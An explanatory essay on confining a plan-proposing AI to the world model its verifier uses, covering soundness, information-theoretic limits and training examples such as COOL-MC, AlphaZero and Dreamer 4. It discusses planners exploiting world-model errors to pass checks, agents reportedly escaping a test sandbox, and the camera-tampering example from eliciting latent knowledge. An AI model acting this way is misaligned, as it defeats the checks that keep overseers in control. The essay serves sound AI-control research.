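# Confining a plan-proposing AI to the knowledge in the world model that checks its plans

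## How plans are checked against a world model, and why the planner's knowledge matters

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of a powerful AI that nobody fully trusts. The AI only proposes plans. Separate software tries to prove, from an explicit mathematical description of the world, that each plan stays within limits people have set, and only plans that pass are carried out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and set out its common structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

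Any world model leaves things out, and the AI may know some of them. If it does, it can propose a plan that passes every check and still does damage. One remedy is to train the AI only inside the world model, so that it has no other source of knowledge about the world. How much this would help depends on what the check establishes.

Most developers today test a finished AI and patch the failures they find. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can miss failures, and that an AI may behave well only because it has detected that it is in a test. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They would like AI to develop as bridge building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

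### The four parts

The *proposer*, or planner, is the AI that generates candidate plans. Formally, it outputs a policy, which is a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The simplest policy is a fixed schedule of actions.

The *world model* describes the environment. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI will observe. It returns a set because the modellers often do not know the exact odds. For example, a model of a power grid might put the chance of a fault tomorrow between 0.1% and 1%, without specifying it further.

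The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the plan keeps to acceptable outcomes. The *verifier*, or checker, computes that number or a range that contains it, and the plan passes if the result falls within bounds that people chose beforehand. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count only levels 8 and above as strong. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on failure, meaning that the true probability of failure is never higher than the one it reports.

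A plan can be checked without anyone understanding the AI that proposed it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so a powerful AI can find the proof while people rely on a checking program that may be only a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly allow the proposer to be a black box with any training history. The guarantee holds if the verifier and the world model together establish that the proposer's output is safe. Training the proposer only inside the world model is a different approach, because it makes the training history part of the case for safety.

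### What a certificate proves

When a plan passes, the verifier issues a certificate, which is a proof that others can recheck. In the strongest case, the certificate shows that the plan meets the specification in every course of events that the world model allows, but it does not cover events that the model leaves out. Proponents of this approach acknowledge the limit. They add that every safety method rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets outsiders see and dispute those assumptions.

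Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about a deployed system:

- The verifier accepts only genuine proofs.
- The logical theory behind the proofs is consistent.
- The formal specification captures what people mean by safety.
- The model fits the system, so that the real system can do nothing that the model cannot.

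The proof assumes all four without establishing any of them. A theorem about numbers needs only the first three, because the fourth applies only to systems that are deployed.

Kang and Kim illustrate a bad fit with an incident from July 2026, when AI agents on an OpenAI test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The people who validated the environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests to other machines. Kang and Kim observe that if someone had proved the environment safe using the testers' model of it, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

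### Soundness and over-approximation

A relative guarantee can carry over to the real world if the model is sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. The model does not also have to be complete, which would mean that everything true about the world follows from it. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, explains this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In Ammann's example, a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50. That can be accurate without being exact, and it is enough for any plan whose safety depends on the temperature staying below 50.

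A *sound over-approximation* is a world model that allows everything that can really happen. It is less precise because it also allows things that can't, which is why it is called an "over-approximation". If a plan is safe in every course of events the model allows, it is also safe in reality, because whatever really happens is among them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behaviour this way. The modellers write down a whole class of things a person might do, and the verifier must establish that the plan is safe for each of them.

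This caution can rule out many useful plans. Ammann suggests clearing a virus as harmless only if none of its proteins could help it into a human cell, and concedes that the rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ammann described the extreme case, a toxicity model that is sound but classifies every substance as possibly unsafe, so nobody could use it to make anything.

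People disagree about whether anyone can build models that are both sound and useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, replied to Ammann that the claim was "risible" and asked for a demonstration project. Ammann does not claim it for every domain. The approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and Ammann does not recommend it for chatbots. The dispute matters because if the world model were always sound, and Kang and Kim's other conditions held, a plan that passed would be safe whatever the proposer knew.

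### Two power lines

When the world model is not sound, an unsafe plan can pass the check. For example, a planner might need to supply 150 MW to a town over two power lines, A and B. The world model gives line A a fixed limit of 100 MW, but the real limit falls to 80 MW on hot days. The model is right about line B, which can carry whatever line A does not. The safety specification forbids any line from carrying more than its limit, so the verifier compares the flow on each line with the limit in the model. A plan that puts more than 80 MW but no more than 100 MW on line A passes, but it overloads the line on a hot day.

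Transmission lines carry less electricity when they get hot, according to the US Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America's Power Grid* (2025). Current heats the conductor, and a conductor that gets too hot sags towards the ground and loses strength. Tsuchida (2026), in *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, gives a rule of thumb that, in a light wind, capacity changes by about 1% for each degree Celsius change in air temperature. By that rule, a fall in capacity from 100 MW to 80 MW corresponds to a day about 20 °C hotter.

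Line limits on real grids are mostly too low, because operators have traditionally used fixed ratings that assume high temperatures and little wind. Such a rating is close to a sound over-approximation, but it leaves capacity unused. Tsuchida reports that adjusting the rating for air temperature typically frees 5% to 15% more capacity, and that taking account of wind as well often frees 10% to 40%. However, FERC, the US energy regulator, warned in its Order 881 of December 2021 that fixed ratings may at times overstate what a line can carry and so endanger reliability. The order requires operators to use ratings that follow the forecast temperature. PJM announced in March 2026 that it was the first regional grid operator to have such ratings in operation, and the operators for New York and much of the Midwest have until 2028 to comply. A world model with the wrong fixed limit is therefore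 a simplified version of a mistake that real operators can make.

A modeller who knew about the heat could fix the example by letting line A's limit be anywhere from 80 to 100 MW. The verifier would then have to show that a plan is safe for every value in that range, so no plan could put more than 80 MW on line A, and line B would have to carry at least 70 MW even in January. This would keep the town safe but leave 20 MW of line A's capacity unused on every cool day.

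### The knowledge gap

The harder case is when no modeller thought of heat, so the world model doesn't include temperature at all. The planner, however, may have gone through *pretraining*, the initial training on a very large body of general text that gives today's AI systems their broad knowledge. That text includes an account of hot power lines.

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, worked out with Ammann and a second co-author, Ben Goldhaber, that there are now two descriptions of the world. One is implicit in the AI and comes from its training. The other is the formal world model, which people can inspect and the verifier uses. The *knowledge gap* is the set of facts about the world that the proposer has and the world model lacks. In the example, it is the fact that line A's limit drops to 80 MW in hot weather.

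Most facts in the gap are harmless. The planner may know the colour of the pylons, or that line A could carry 110 MW in a hard frost. In the second case the model only understates the line's capacity, so a plan that passes is still safe. A fact in the gap becomes dangerous where the model is unsound, meaning that it rules out something that can happen.

The model contains the same error whoever does the planning, but the planner's knowledge can change how often a plan runs into it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for a faulty model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is about 90%. It holds only if $\epsilon$ covers the plan in question. If operators estimate $\epsilon$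 from ordinary days, the estimate doesn't cover a plan that saves its heaviest load on line A for the hottest afternoon of the year, though the verifier would still pass that plan.

A planner might do such a thing because it has aims of its own, or because its training rewarded something that an overload happens to bring about. The arrangement is meant for AI systems whose aims nobody can vouch for, and Ammann describes it as a way to contain and use such systems without first aligning them. The 2024 paper also includes a monitor that watches for signs that the model is inaccurate and hands over to a backup system when it finds them. Because the monitor works from observations, it may respond only once line A is already overheating.

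Developers can add a missing fact to the world model once someone notices it, and *confinement* is a remedy for the gaps nobody has noticed. Developers train the planner so that everything it learns about the world comes through the world model, an idea with roots in Dalrymple's earlier Open Agency Architecture. A planner trained this way knows line A only as the model represents it, as a 100 MW line, and has never come across temperature. In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar idea for a different purpose, automating the writing of proofs. Their agent would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science. It would have no other significant knowledge of the world, and they expect that to limit its potential for seeking power.

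Confinement requires that a planner know no more than its checker, but it is not entirely clear what this means, since a capable planner can work out things that nobody told it. Confinement may also be hard to achieve, because knowledge could reach the planner by *leakage* from leftover pretraining, details that engineers unintentionally build into a simulator, or trials on the real grid.

Confinement would prevent *knowing exploitation*, which is choosing a plan because one knows the world model is wrong about it. A planner with no knowledge of heat could not do this, but it might still put 100 MW on line A because the model scores that plan well. This is *unknowing exploitation*, and the line would get just as hot. Confinement also has a *capability cost*, the performance lost because the planner lacks knowledge from outside the world model. It is unclear who would accept a less capable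 planner while competitors use unconfined ones. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is already funding work on languages for writing world models.

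## What it means for a planner to know no more than its checker

A planner can know more than its checker in two ways. It may have facts that the world model lacks, such as the effect of heat on line A. It may also have worked out consequences of the world model that the checker has missed. Confinement is meant to keep out the extra facts, and it can succeed in a sense that information theory makes exact. A confined planner can still work out many more consequences than the checker does.

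### Facts about the world

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* $H(X)$ of an unknown quantity $X$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers someone would need, on average, to find out its value, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it as

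$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy left in $X$ for someone who knows $Y$. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when the two quantities are independent. A conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$, measures what $Y$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already has $Z$.

Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $M$ for the world model and $\pi$ for the trained planner. The theory treats all three as random, because the world could have been different, and a different world might have led to a different model and planner.

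Suppose developers compute $\pi$ using only $M$ and some random numbers, such as the starting weights of a neural network. The world then affects the planner only through the world model. This makes $W$, $M$ and $\pi$ a *Markov chain*, written $W \to M \to \pi$, which means that $W$ and $\pi$ are independent given $M$, or $I(W;\pi \mid M) = 0$. Someone who has the world model can learn nothing more about the world by studying the planner.

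The *data processing inequality* follows from this. The information that $M$ and $\pi$ together carry about $W$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(W;(M,\pi)) = I(W;M) + I(W;\pi \mid M) = I(W;\pi) + I(W;M \mid \pi).$$

In the first split, the term $I(W;\pi \mid M)$ is zero, so the total is just $I(W;M)$. In the second, the term $I(W;M \mid \pi)$ cannot be negative, so $I(W;\pi)$ is at most the total. Therefore

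$$I(W;\pi) \le I(W;M).$$

The planner cannot end up with more information about the world than the world model contained, no matter how large the planner is or how long it trains.

### An example with two bits

Suppose only two facts about the grid matter. Demand peaks either in the morning or in the evening, and line A either loses capacity in heat or doesn't. The two facts are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way, so $W$ holds two bits. The modellers recorded when demand peaks but never thought about heat, so $I(W;M) = 1$. A planner trained in $M$ can learn when demand peaks, which is one bit, but nothing about how heat affects line A.

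Zero bits is a strong condition. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, implies that any guess about a yes-or-no question with a full bit of uncertainty left has an error rate of at least one half. So nobody could use this planner to predict whether line A loses capacity in heat any better than by tossing a coin. With zero bits, the planner would also put 100 MW on line A equally often whether or not the line loses capacity.

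The data processing inequality alone would not guarantee this, because it compares only amounts of information. Four possible planners show the difference:

| What the planner has learned | $I(W;\pi)$ | $I(W;\pi \mid M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| When demand peaks | 1 | 0 |
| Whether line A loses capacity in heat | 1 | 1 |
| Both facts | 2 | 1 |
| Only whether demand peaks in the evening exactly when line A loses capacity | 1 | 1 |

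The planner with knowledge only of heat has one bit, as much as the world model, so it satisfies the inequality even though confinement should keep out exactly that knowledge. The planner in the last row reveals nothing about heat on its own, so developers who tested it for knowledge of heat would find none. Combined with the world model, which gives the time of the peak, it reveals the answer exactly. Tulsiani uses the same construction to show that conditioning can increase mutual information. The better definition of confinement is therefore $I(W;\pi \mid M) = 0$, which only the first planner satisfies.

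Under this definition, the planner may still know something about what the modellers left out, as long as anyone could infer it from $M$. Suppose the two facts were related, so that line A loses capacity in three quarters of the worlds with an evening peak and in one quarter of those with a morning peak. Then the time of the peak would give about 0.19 bits of information about heat, and a confined planner could have those 0.19 bits too.

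The theorem needs three premises:

- **No other data.** Nothing that depends on the world may enter training except through $M$. People also write the safety specification and the rule that scores plans, so these have to count as part of $M$ or be free of any information that $M$ lacks.
- **Independent randomness.** Bun (2019), in *Introduction to Information Complexity*, describes the case of a randomised function whose randomness is independent of everything else. A training program that took its random numbers from live readings of the grid would violate this.
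- **No human choices informed by the world.** Developers decide on the network's design, the length of training and which of several trained planners to keep. If an engineer chooses between two planners by looking at how each performed on a real hot day, that choice can add up to one bit that $M$ does not contain.

### Consequences of the model

A short program containing the rules of chess could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to its end, so by the measures above, someone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about which move is best. In practice, the search would take far too long. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes, yet the networks of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, contain tens of millions of parameters. Classical information theory implies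 that AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its training, and they think this conclusion clearly misses something.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether some of what AlphaZero had learned was new to the best human players. They searched its internal representations for concepts and kept those that they could teach to a weaker version of the program and that were better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts.

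Before the study phase, the four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choice in 13 of 52 positions, and afterwards in 24 of 51. All four improved, one of them from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts and worse on 2. Four players is a small sample, and the positions may have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the study phase may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Still, the experiment isolates the effect well in one respect, because the grandmasters already knew the rules perfectly and whatever they learned from AlphaZero was a consequence of those rules.

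Standard formal accounts of knowledge have a problem called logical omniscience: they make everyone know all the logical consequences of what they know (Halpern and Pucella, *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*). Anyone who has read the rules of chess would then know the best move in every position. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable amount of time. That fits the chess case but doesn't set a clear boundary on what someone knows. If we assume that anyone who can quickly compute two quantities can also quickly compute their sum, and keep applying rules like that, we soon conclude that they can compute anything.

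### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

There are at least two ways to change the mathematics so that computing power counts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. They define $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ as the lowest average error, measured in bits, that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. *Usable information* is the improvement that $X$ brings over having no input at all:

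$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, the two quantities can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages contain the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but their usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts them. Computation can therefore increase usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. The inequality still holds, since *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information.

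Let $Y$ be the answer to a hard question about the world model $M$, such as whether some sequence of 40 switching operations ever overloads line B in the model. $M$ determines $Y$, so $I(Y;\pi \mid M) = 0$. But a checker with limited computing power may be unable to compute $Y$ from $M$, while a well-trained planner may know it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information, which measures what an observer can use from one source beyond what another source provides. By that measure, even a perfectly confined planner can give its checker information that the checker could not extract from $M$ itself.

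Finzi and colleagues object that usable information limits only the time an observer takes to apply a prediction method, and ignores the time needed to find one. It also measures how unpredictable the data remain, when the more interesting quantity may be how much the observer has learned. They propose a measure called *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. For a dataset $X$, they consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$, and choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

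$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data given the program. Epiplexity is the length of $P^*$, and measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, measures what still looks random to that observer.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained neural networks to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The rules are about equally short, but the results differed greatly:

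- With rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the outcome, and there was little to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress, because the outcome looked random to them.
- With rule 54, they kept improving slowly and picked up a lot of structure.

A learner can therefore gain a great deal of knowledge or none from data generated by a simple rule, and you can't tell which from the rule's length.

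A learner can even acquire methods that are not in the program that produced its data. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for what follows each symbol, and hid part of the table from the network. The generating program only looked up probabilities and drew symbols. The network learned to do that for the visible part of the table, but also learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence so far. A planner trained in a simulator may likewise develop skills that no one programmed into the simulator.

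How much structure there is to learn depends on the observer's computing power. When Finzi and colleagues gave networks more computation on rule 54, past a certain point the networks that wrote out intermediate steps suddenly did better with a much simpler program, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step and no longer needed shortcuts. The amount of structure also depends on whether the observer has the source code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a learner who sees only a simulator's output can learn from it, but that the epiplexity of that output can collapse for someone who has the code.

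A checker holds the world model, so it has the code and can run it to find out what happens in any single run of a given plan. This is much less than knowing which of billions of possible plans contains a rare failure, just as knowing the rules of chess lets someone verify that a move is legal without knowing which move is best. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, not its relevance to any particular task. A high value would show that a confined planner had learned a lot from the world model, but not whether any of it was dangerous.

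### When it matters that the planner has worked out more

If its premises hold, confinement can keep the planner from having facts that the checker lacks. It doesn't keep the planner from working out consequences of their shared facts that the checker has not worked out. Whether that is dangerous depends mostly on the checker.

A sound verifier does not need the planner's insight, because checking a plan can be much easier than finding one. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case, the one-way functions that modern cryptography depends on. A computer can calculate such a function quickly, but no fast method is known for working backwards from the output to an input. Someone who has the input can immediately prove it to a checker who could never have found it. If a plan is too complicated for the verifier to prove safe, the verifier rejects it, and the only loss is a possibly useful plan.

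A checker that relies on sampling is more likely to miss a rare failure. Suppose the world model puts each line's chance of a fault on a given day anywhere between 0.1% and 1%, with faults on different lines independent. The specification allows a daily risk of failure of at most 1 in 100,000. The planner proposes a plan that fails only if two particular lines have faults on the same day, so its daily risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. A verifier that covers the whole range will find the worst case and reject the plan. A checker that simulates 1,000 days, even at the worst fault rate, has a chance of $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, of seeing no failure.

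With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean runs show only that the risk is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the checker would need about 300,000 clean runs. The danger is in treating a smaller sample as proof. A planner that has learned where the rare failures are can also choose plans that lead to them, whereas a randomly chosen plan seldom would.

Human checkers are probably in a worse position. The grandmasters had complete rules and were expected to analyse each position at length, yet they still missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves at first. Schut and colleagues had selected those positions to be unfamiliar, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary play, but a planner could make the same kind of selection to get something past a human reader. Even a sound verifier depends on people to write the safety specification. If the specification mentions only line limits,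 the planner may respect every limit by cutting off a hospital, and the verifier would correctly certify that plan because the specification omits the hospital.

### Comparison with eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a similar problem with an unconfined AI. In their example, the AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor must account for such changes to forecast the video correctly, but people watching the video can't see them.

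Two of their examples match the distinction between consequences and facts. In the first, the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A human operator builds a plan around vulnerability 9, while a human observer checks for vulnerabilities 12, 90 and 17 and concludes nothing is wrong. The observer would understand the plan if someone explained it, and could in principle have found it by checking all 100. In the second, the AI corrupts the computer's memory by using a fact about transistors that depends on physics no human understands. That fact is missing from the observer's picture of the world, however carefully the observer reasons.

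Christiano and colleagues want to train the AI to report what it knows. Their simplest proposal is to train it on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. But the AI might instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Its answers would match honest ones throughout training and differ only when the AI does something that people cannot detect.

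Confinement avoids part of this problem. If the world model omits the fact about transistors and the premises of the theorem hold, the planner doesn't have that fact to hide. It could still find vulnerability 9 if the world model includes the camera's software, so developers might still want it to explain its plans. A claim about vulnerability 9 is a claim about the world model, so they could test it by running the model, whereas the observers in the vault have no way to test a claim about physics they don't understand.

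## How a planner is trained entirely inside a world model

Whether a planner is confined depends on how its developers trained it. Most designs use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. A confined planner would try its actions only in the world model. Several working systems come close to this, but most also use some outside knowledge.

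### The training loop

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that trains a planner in a formal model and then verifies it in that same model. A second paper titled *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to the upkeep of three bridges. Each bridge has a condition between 9 (excellent) and 0 (failed). An unrepaired bridge loses at most one point a year, and the loss becomes more likely as its condition gets worse. The planner has a budget of 10 units for every four years. A minor repair to one bridge costs 1 unit, a major repair 2 and a replacement 4.

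The loop runs as follows:

1. The model supplies a starting state. Each bridge starts at 7, 8 or 9 with equal odds. The planner receives seven numbers, including the three conditions, the money left and the year.
2. The planner acts. A neural network turns the seven numbers into one of 63 combinations of repairs.
3. The model returns the next state and a score. The score is $1 - c/12$ for each year in which no bridge fails, where $c$ is the cost of that year's repairs. If a bridge fails, the run ends and the planner earns nothing more.
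4. The training program updates the planner, so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Gross repeated steps 1 to 4 for 10,000 runs of up to 20 years each.
5. The verifier examines the result. It follows the trained planner through every state that the planner can reach in the model, and computes the exact probability that a bridge fails.

Step 4 aims to maximise the expected total score,

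$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the score in year $t$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later years count slightly less.

The trained planner could reach 27,856 states, and the verifier took 51 seconds to find a failure probability of 3.55% over 20 years. This planner would meet a specification that allowed a 5% chance of failure, but not one that allowed 1%. The whole model has only 156,579 states, so Gross could also search it completely, and found a plan with no risk of failure that training had missed. Planners are trained because a complete search takes too long in larger models. Gross made up most of the odds of deterioration, so the figures aren't evidence about real bridges.

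Outside knowledge can enter this loop at four points:

| Entry point | How outside knowledge could enter | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A pretrained network brings along what it learned before | A small network trained for this task |
| Design of the score | People reward or penalise things because of facts that the model lacks | Gross made survival count for more than money |
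| Choice among candidates | Developers keep the planner that did best in a real trial | Gross reports a single training run |
| Live inputs | Readings from the real world carry facts that the model lacks | Seven numbers, all of them quantities in the model |

After training, a planner still needs live readings to respond to events. If each reading is a quantity in the model, it identifies which of the model's states the planner is in, but a long series of readings could still reveal that real bridges decay faster than the model predicts. COOL-MC prevents this by accepting only planners without memory, whose actions depend on the current reading alone. If a planner kept learning during use, earlier readings could still affect its actions.

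A planner can also learn unwanted behavior from the score without any outside knowledge. Gross fed the trained planner a false date so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years, and the failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. In this simple case of unknowing exploitation, the planner had apparently learned to skimp on repairs near the end, because the model stops at year 20 and the score doesn't penalize a later collapse.

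### Search over an explicit model

The strictest way to confine a planner is to use one that does not learn. A classical planner is a search program that reads a *domain file*, which lists each possible action, the conditions it requires and its effects. Anyone can read the file to see everything the planner knows. But somebody has to write the file, and search slows down badly as the number of possible plans grows.

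Language models can now write a world model as code. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules and the records of five games. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves in any position, applies a move and reports who has won. The researchers tested the program against the recorded games and sent any errors back to Gemini for correction, up to 500 times. *Monte Carlo tree search* then chose the moves. It plays out many possible continuations inside the program, trying moves more often if they have gone well so far. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the search needs no training and can start as soon as the program is correct.

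The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. The search player beat or matched it in nine of ten games. Lehrach and colleagues had invented four of the ten, so that Gemini could not have met them in training. The results for the five games without hidden information need some care, because many of the wins were forfeits, in which Gemini tried an illegal move or failed to produce one:

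| Game | Wins in 200 games | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 |

The backgammon and chess results mostly show that Gemini could not follow the rules. Connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence that searching a written model produces good plans. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the comparison with OpenAI models and got a similar result, 29 wins to 1 in connect four. Running the language models for all of that paper's experiments cost about $2.

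This works only if the program is correct. Gemini never wrote a correct version of gin rummy, and the player that searched Gemini's version forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that searched the true rules. Aguilar Martín found that a program can also pass its tests and still lack a rule that seldom applies but decides games.

This design confines the search but not the language model. That is mostly acceptable, because Gemini's knowledge goes into the program, where people can read it, and a verifier would use the same program. But Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini write functions that estimate how good a position is, and the search used them in two games. These functions are part of the planner, so they could give it whatever Gemini knew about strategy without that knowledge passing through the world model. This is harmless in a board game. On the power grid, if the plan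 includes dates, a language model that knew about heat could write a function that rates a full load on line A differently in July, and the world model would not include the reason.

Lehrach and colleagues also trained neural networks entirely inside the written programs. A network trained by making 10 million moves against an opponent that moved at random. They trained five networks for each role and kept the one that did best against that opponent. In connect four, the chosen networks won 92 of 100 games against Gemini when moving first but only 2 of 100 when moving second, and they lost all 200 games against tree search in the same program. The networks may have been so uneven because a random opponent exploits few mistakes.

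### Self-play under exact rules

A planner that plays against itself always has an opponent of equal strength. AlphaZero, the chess program whose concepts the grandmasters studied, learned this way. It started with random weights and had the rules of the game but no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

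AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns two things: a probability $p$ for each move, and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Tree search uses both to decide which continuations to explore, and returns its own probabilities $q$, which are usually better than $p$ because the search has looked ahead. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the rules then give the result $z$, which is $+1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

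$$(z - v)^2 - q^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, so that the next search starts from better guesses. The third keeps the weights small.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the best program for shogi, or Japanese chess, by 90 games to 8, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier version of its predecessor. During training it found each of the 12 most common human chess openings on its own, because they too follow from the rules.

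AlphaZero comes close to perfect confinement. Its inputs describe the board using only the rules, and the score is the result of the game. Silver and colleagues kept updating a single network, so they didn't choose among candidates, whereas its predecessor had replaced its best player only when a new one won 55% of their games. They did carry over some training settings from earlier work on Go, which is a very small amount of outside information.

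All this was easier because the rules of chess are exact. The world model and the world are the same, so the world contains no extra knowledge that could leak into the planner. AlphaZero is strong evidence that a planner can become extremely capable inside a model, but we can learn little from it about what happens when the model is wrong. Its skill was also specific to the model it trained in. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, so each game needed a separate network.

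### Reinforcement learning inside a learned model

Exact rules are rarely available outside of games, and one alternative is to learn the model from recordings, as the Dreamer programs do. An earlier version was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), but it learned by playing the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which does not play the game at all during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of video of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions.

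Training has three phases. First, a large neural network learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions, which makes it a simulator of the game. Second, the researchers attach small networks, called heads, to the simulator. The policy head learns to imitate what the human players did, and the reward head learns to predict when a task, such as crafting a tool, succeeds. Third, the policy head practises inside the simulator. Each practice run starts from a moment in the recordings, the simulator generates what follows, and the reward head scores it.

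Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, but the task takes more than 20,000 actions, and no earlier program had done it from recordings alone. The researchers also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the simulator, and 14 of them worked as in the real game. The simulator's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

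Dreamer 4 is less confined than the phrase "trained inside a world model" suggests, because its policy starts by imitating human play. Even in the third phase, the training penalises the policy for acting very differently from a frozen copy of that imitator. The researchers also gave it the sequence of tasks that leads to a diamond.

In the notation of the previous section, let $D$ stand for the recordings. If we ignore the sequence of tasks and other choices the researchers made, the world affects the model and the planner only through the recordings, so $W \to D \to (M, \pi)$ and $I(W;\pi \mid D) = 0$. The planner therefore has no information about the game that is not in the recordings. But confinement requires $I(W;\pi \mid M) = 0$, which does not follow. If players in the recordings avoid a kind of ledge that the simulator wrongly shows as safe, the policy can learn to avoid it too,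 and would then contain information about the game that the model lacks.

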